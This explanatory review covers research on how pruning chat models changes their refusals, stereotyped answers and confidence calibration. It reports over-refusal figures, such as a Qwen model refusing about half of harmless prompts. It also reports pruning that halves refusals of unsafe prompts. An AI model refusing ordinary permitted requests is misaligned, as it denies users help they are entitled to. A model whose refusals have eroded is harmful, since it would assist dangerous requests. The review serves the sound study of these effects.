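Someone who prunes a chat model for one task usually still wants it to refuse dangerous requests. Test questions for that task don't measure this, and neither does perplexity.

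In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four small chat models (1.2 to 1.7 billion weights), using cosine similarity to choose which layers to remove. They tested each model on 100 unsafe prompts and 100 harmless prompts that an overly cautious model might refuse. The original models refused 66% to 97% of the unsafe prompts, and the pruned models refused 29% to 51%.

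These pruned models were badly damaged overall, keeping at most 7% of their original scores on arithmetic and on calling software functions. When they didn't refuse, some of their responses may therefore have been garbled text rather than harmful help. The researchers counted a response as a refusal if its first 300 characters contained one of 27 typical refusal phrases, and they did not judge whether the other responses were harmful.

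Retraining changed how often the models refused unsafe and harmless prompts, and the effect depended on the retraining data. The original Qwen 2.5 1.5B refused 97% of the unsafe prompts but also 51% of the harmless ones. After retraining on a mixture that included safety examples, it again refused more than half of the harmless prompts. After retraining on a mixture without safety examples, it refused 50% of the unsafe prompts and 6% of the harmless ones.

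A combined score would barely show this change. Averaging the share of unsafe prompts refused with the share of harmless prompts answered gives 73% for the original model and 72% for the one retrained without safety examples, although the retrained model refuses only about half as many unsafe prompts. Dhoka and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both rates.

A pruning criterion can also protect refusals. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) describes a method that chooses which parts of the model to prune for each prompt. If a prompt resembles known harmful ones, the method keeps the parts that are critical for safe behaviour. For the same amount of computation, refusal rates were up to 50% higher than with Probe Pruning, which also adapts to each prompt but lacks this protection.

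*Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) uses pruning to make a model safer than the original. On one test set, the refusal rate rose from 55.7% to 93.2%. Pruning made refusal phrases more probable and the opening words of unsafe answers less probable. Whether pruning weakens or strengthens refusals therefore depends on what the pruning criterion rewards. As with the Qwen model, a higher refusal rate is an improvement only if the model doesn't also refuse many more harmless requests.

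### Stereotyped answers

Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, tested pruned models on 12,148 questions that don't contain enough information to answer. A question might describe two people and ask which did something wrong. One option names the person who fits a stereotype, another names the other person, and the correct option is that the answer cannot be determined. The table shows how often models pruned with Wanda chose the stereotyped option, and how much their perplexity rose with half the weights deleted.

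| Model | Rise in perplexity, 50% deleted | Stereotyped answers, unpruned | 50% deleted | 70% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 46.5% | 6.5% | 6.5% | 33.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 3.5% | 28.2% | 51.9% | 40.5% |
| Phi 3.5 mini | 27.6% | 14.9% | 14.4% | 38.1% |

With half the weights removed, perplexity was a misleading guide to whether a model gave more stereotyped answers. Mistral gave nearly twice as many although its perplexity hardly changed, and Gemma's answers stayed the same even though its perplexity rose the most.

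Guessing among three options would give 33.3%. Mistral's 51.9% is well above that, so pruning shifted its answers towards stereotypes. Gemma's 33.2% at the higher pruning ratio looks like guessing. Rath and Maliakkal also report that, of the questions that never drew a stereotyped answer before pruning, 47% to 59% drew at least one in five attempts after 70% of the weights were removed. Guessing could also produce figures in this range. A model that guessed afresh each time would give at least one stereotyped answer on 87% of the questions, and one that kept repeating its first guess would do so on 33%.

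The same questions test one aspect of truthfulness, which is whether a model chooses "cannot be determined" when it has too little information to answer. Gemma chose that option 92.9% of the time before pruning and 33.7% with 70% of its weights deleted. Mistral's rate fell from 60.5% to 26.5%, and Phi's from 79.8% to 27.0%.

Proskurina, Metzler and colleagues (2026), in *Debias-SparseGPT*, add a term for bias to the reconstruction error that SparseGPT minimises. They calibrate on pairs of sentences that differ only in the social group they mention. If $X_0$ and $X_1$ are the inputs that the two sentences produce, the new objective is

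$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|(W-\widehat{W})X_0\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\|(W-\widehat{W})X_1\|^2 + \|(W-\widehat{W})(X_0 - X_1)\|^2$$

The last term penalises any change in the difference between the weight matrix's outputs for the two sentences. It adds little computation, because it only changes the matrix $H$ that SparseGPT already uses to score and adjust the weights.

Proskurina and colleagues measured how often models correctly chose "not stated" on UnQover, another set of questions that don't give enough information to answer. With a quarter of its weights deleted, Llama 3.1 8B scored 35.6% with SparseGPT and 60.5% with the new objective, at almost the same perplexity. The size of this gain is puzzling because the unpruned model scored only 30.1%, and the added term is designed to preserve the original's differences between groups, including any bias, not to reduce them. They suggest that Llama's answers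 shifted easily because its confidence in them was low to begin with. The gains on Vicuna, Qwen and DeepSeek models were only two to four points.

Narrow calibration data also caused problems under the stricter 2:4 pattern, even though the text was about the behaviour that the researchers wanted to protect. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 28.5% on UnQover with SparseGPT and 24.9% with the new objective, compared with 73.2% for the unpruned model. The paired sentences used for calibration contained only about 4,000 different tokens. Adding 256 general conversations raised the scores to 42.5% and 47.3%, and with the new objective MMLU accuracy also rose from 48.2% to 54.2%.

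Pruning does not always increase bias. When SparseGPT deleted half of Qwen's weights without a fixed pattern, the model's UnQover score improved from 73.2% to 78.4%. *WINA* (2025), which skips part of the computation for each token instead of deleting weights, reports no systematic increase either. Its test, CrowS-Pairs, measures how often a model gives a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a matching one about another group, so 50% is neutral. Bias was lower than in the original models in 12 of 16 comparisons for gender, 14 of 16 for race and 9 of 16 for religion. But damage that makes a model's rankings random also moves its score towards 50%, so some of this improvement may come from lost ability.

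### Confidence that matches accuracy

Users who rely on a model's probabilities, for example to decide which answers a person should check, need those probabilities to be realistic. A model's confidence is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% probability are right about 80% of the time. (This meaning of "calibrated" has nothing to do with calibration data.)

Pruning can change a model's confidence in its answers without changing its accuracy. Suppose a model gives the right one of two options a probability of 0.90, and pruning halves the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. The right option's probability falls to 0.75, but the model still chooses it. If this happens on every question, accuracy stays the same.

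The usual measure sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, $n$ is the total number of answers, and $\mathrm{acc}_b$ and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ are the group's accuracy and average confidence. The ideal score is zero.

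Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, removed up to 16 attention components from each of five models, selected using cosine scores computed on C4. Removing eight lowered accuracy by less than six points in most cases. But in the Mistral and Llama models, calibration error grew with the number of components removed, and it sometimes fluctuated much more than accuracy did. In the Qwen models, calibration error fell on sentiment tests. Tropeano and colleagues suggest that confidence and accuracy both dropped there, which narrowed the gap between them without improving the model.

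*Calibration-Preserving Pruning* (2026) makes reliable confidence part of the pruning criterion. It compares this method with criteria that use ordinary gradients from labelled examples, to check that the method adds something. It also mentions a simpler remedy, temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a single number fitted after training. Dividing by 0.5 would completely repair the two-option example, because it would double the log-odds back to their original value. Temperature scaling would not help if pruning had made the model overconfident on some kinds of question and underconfident on others.
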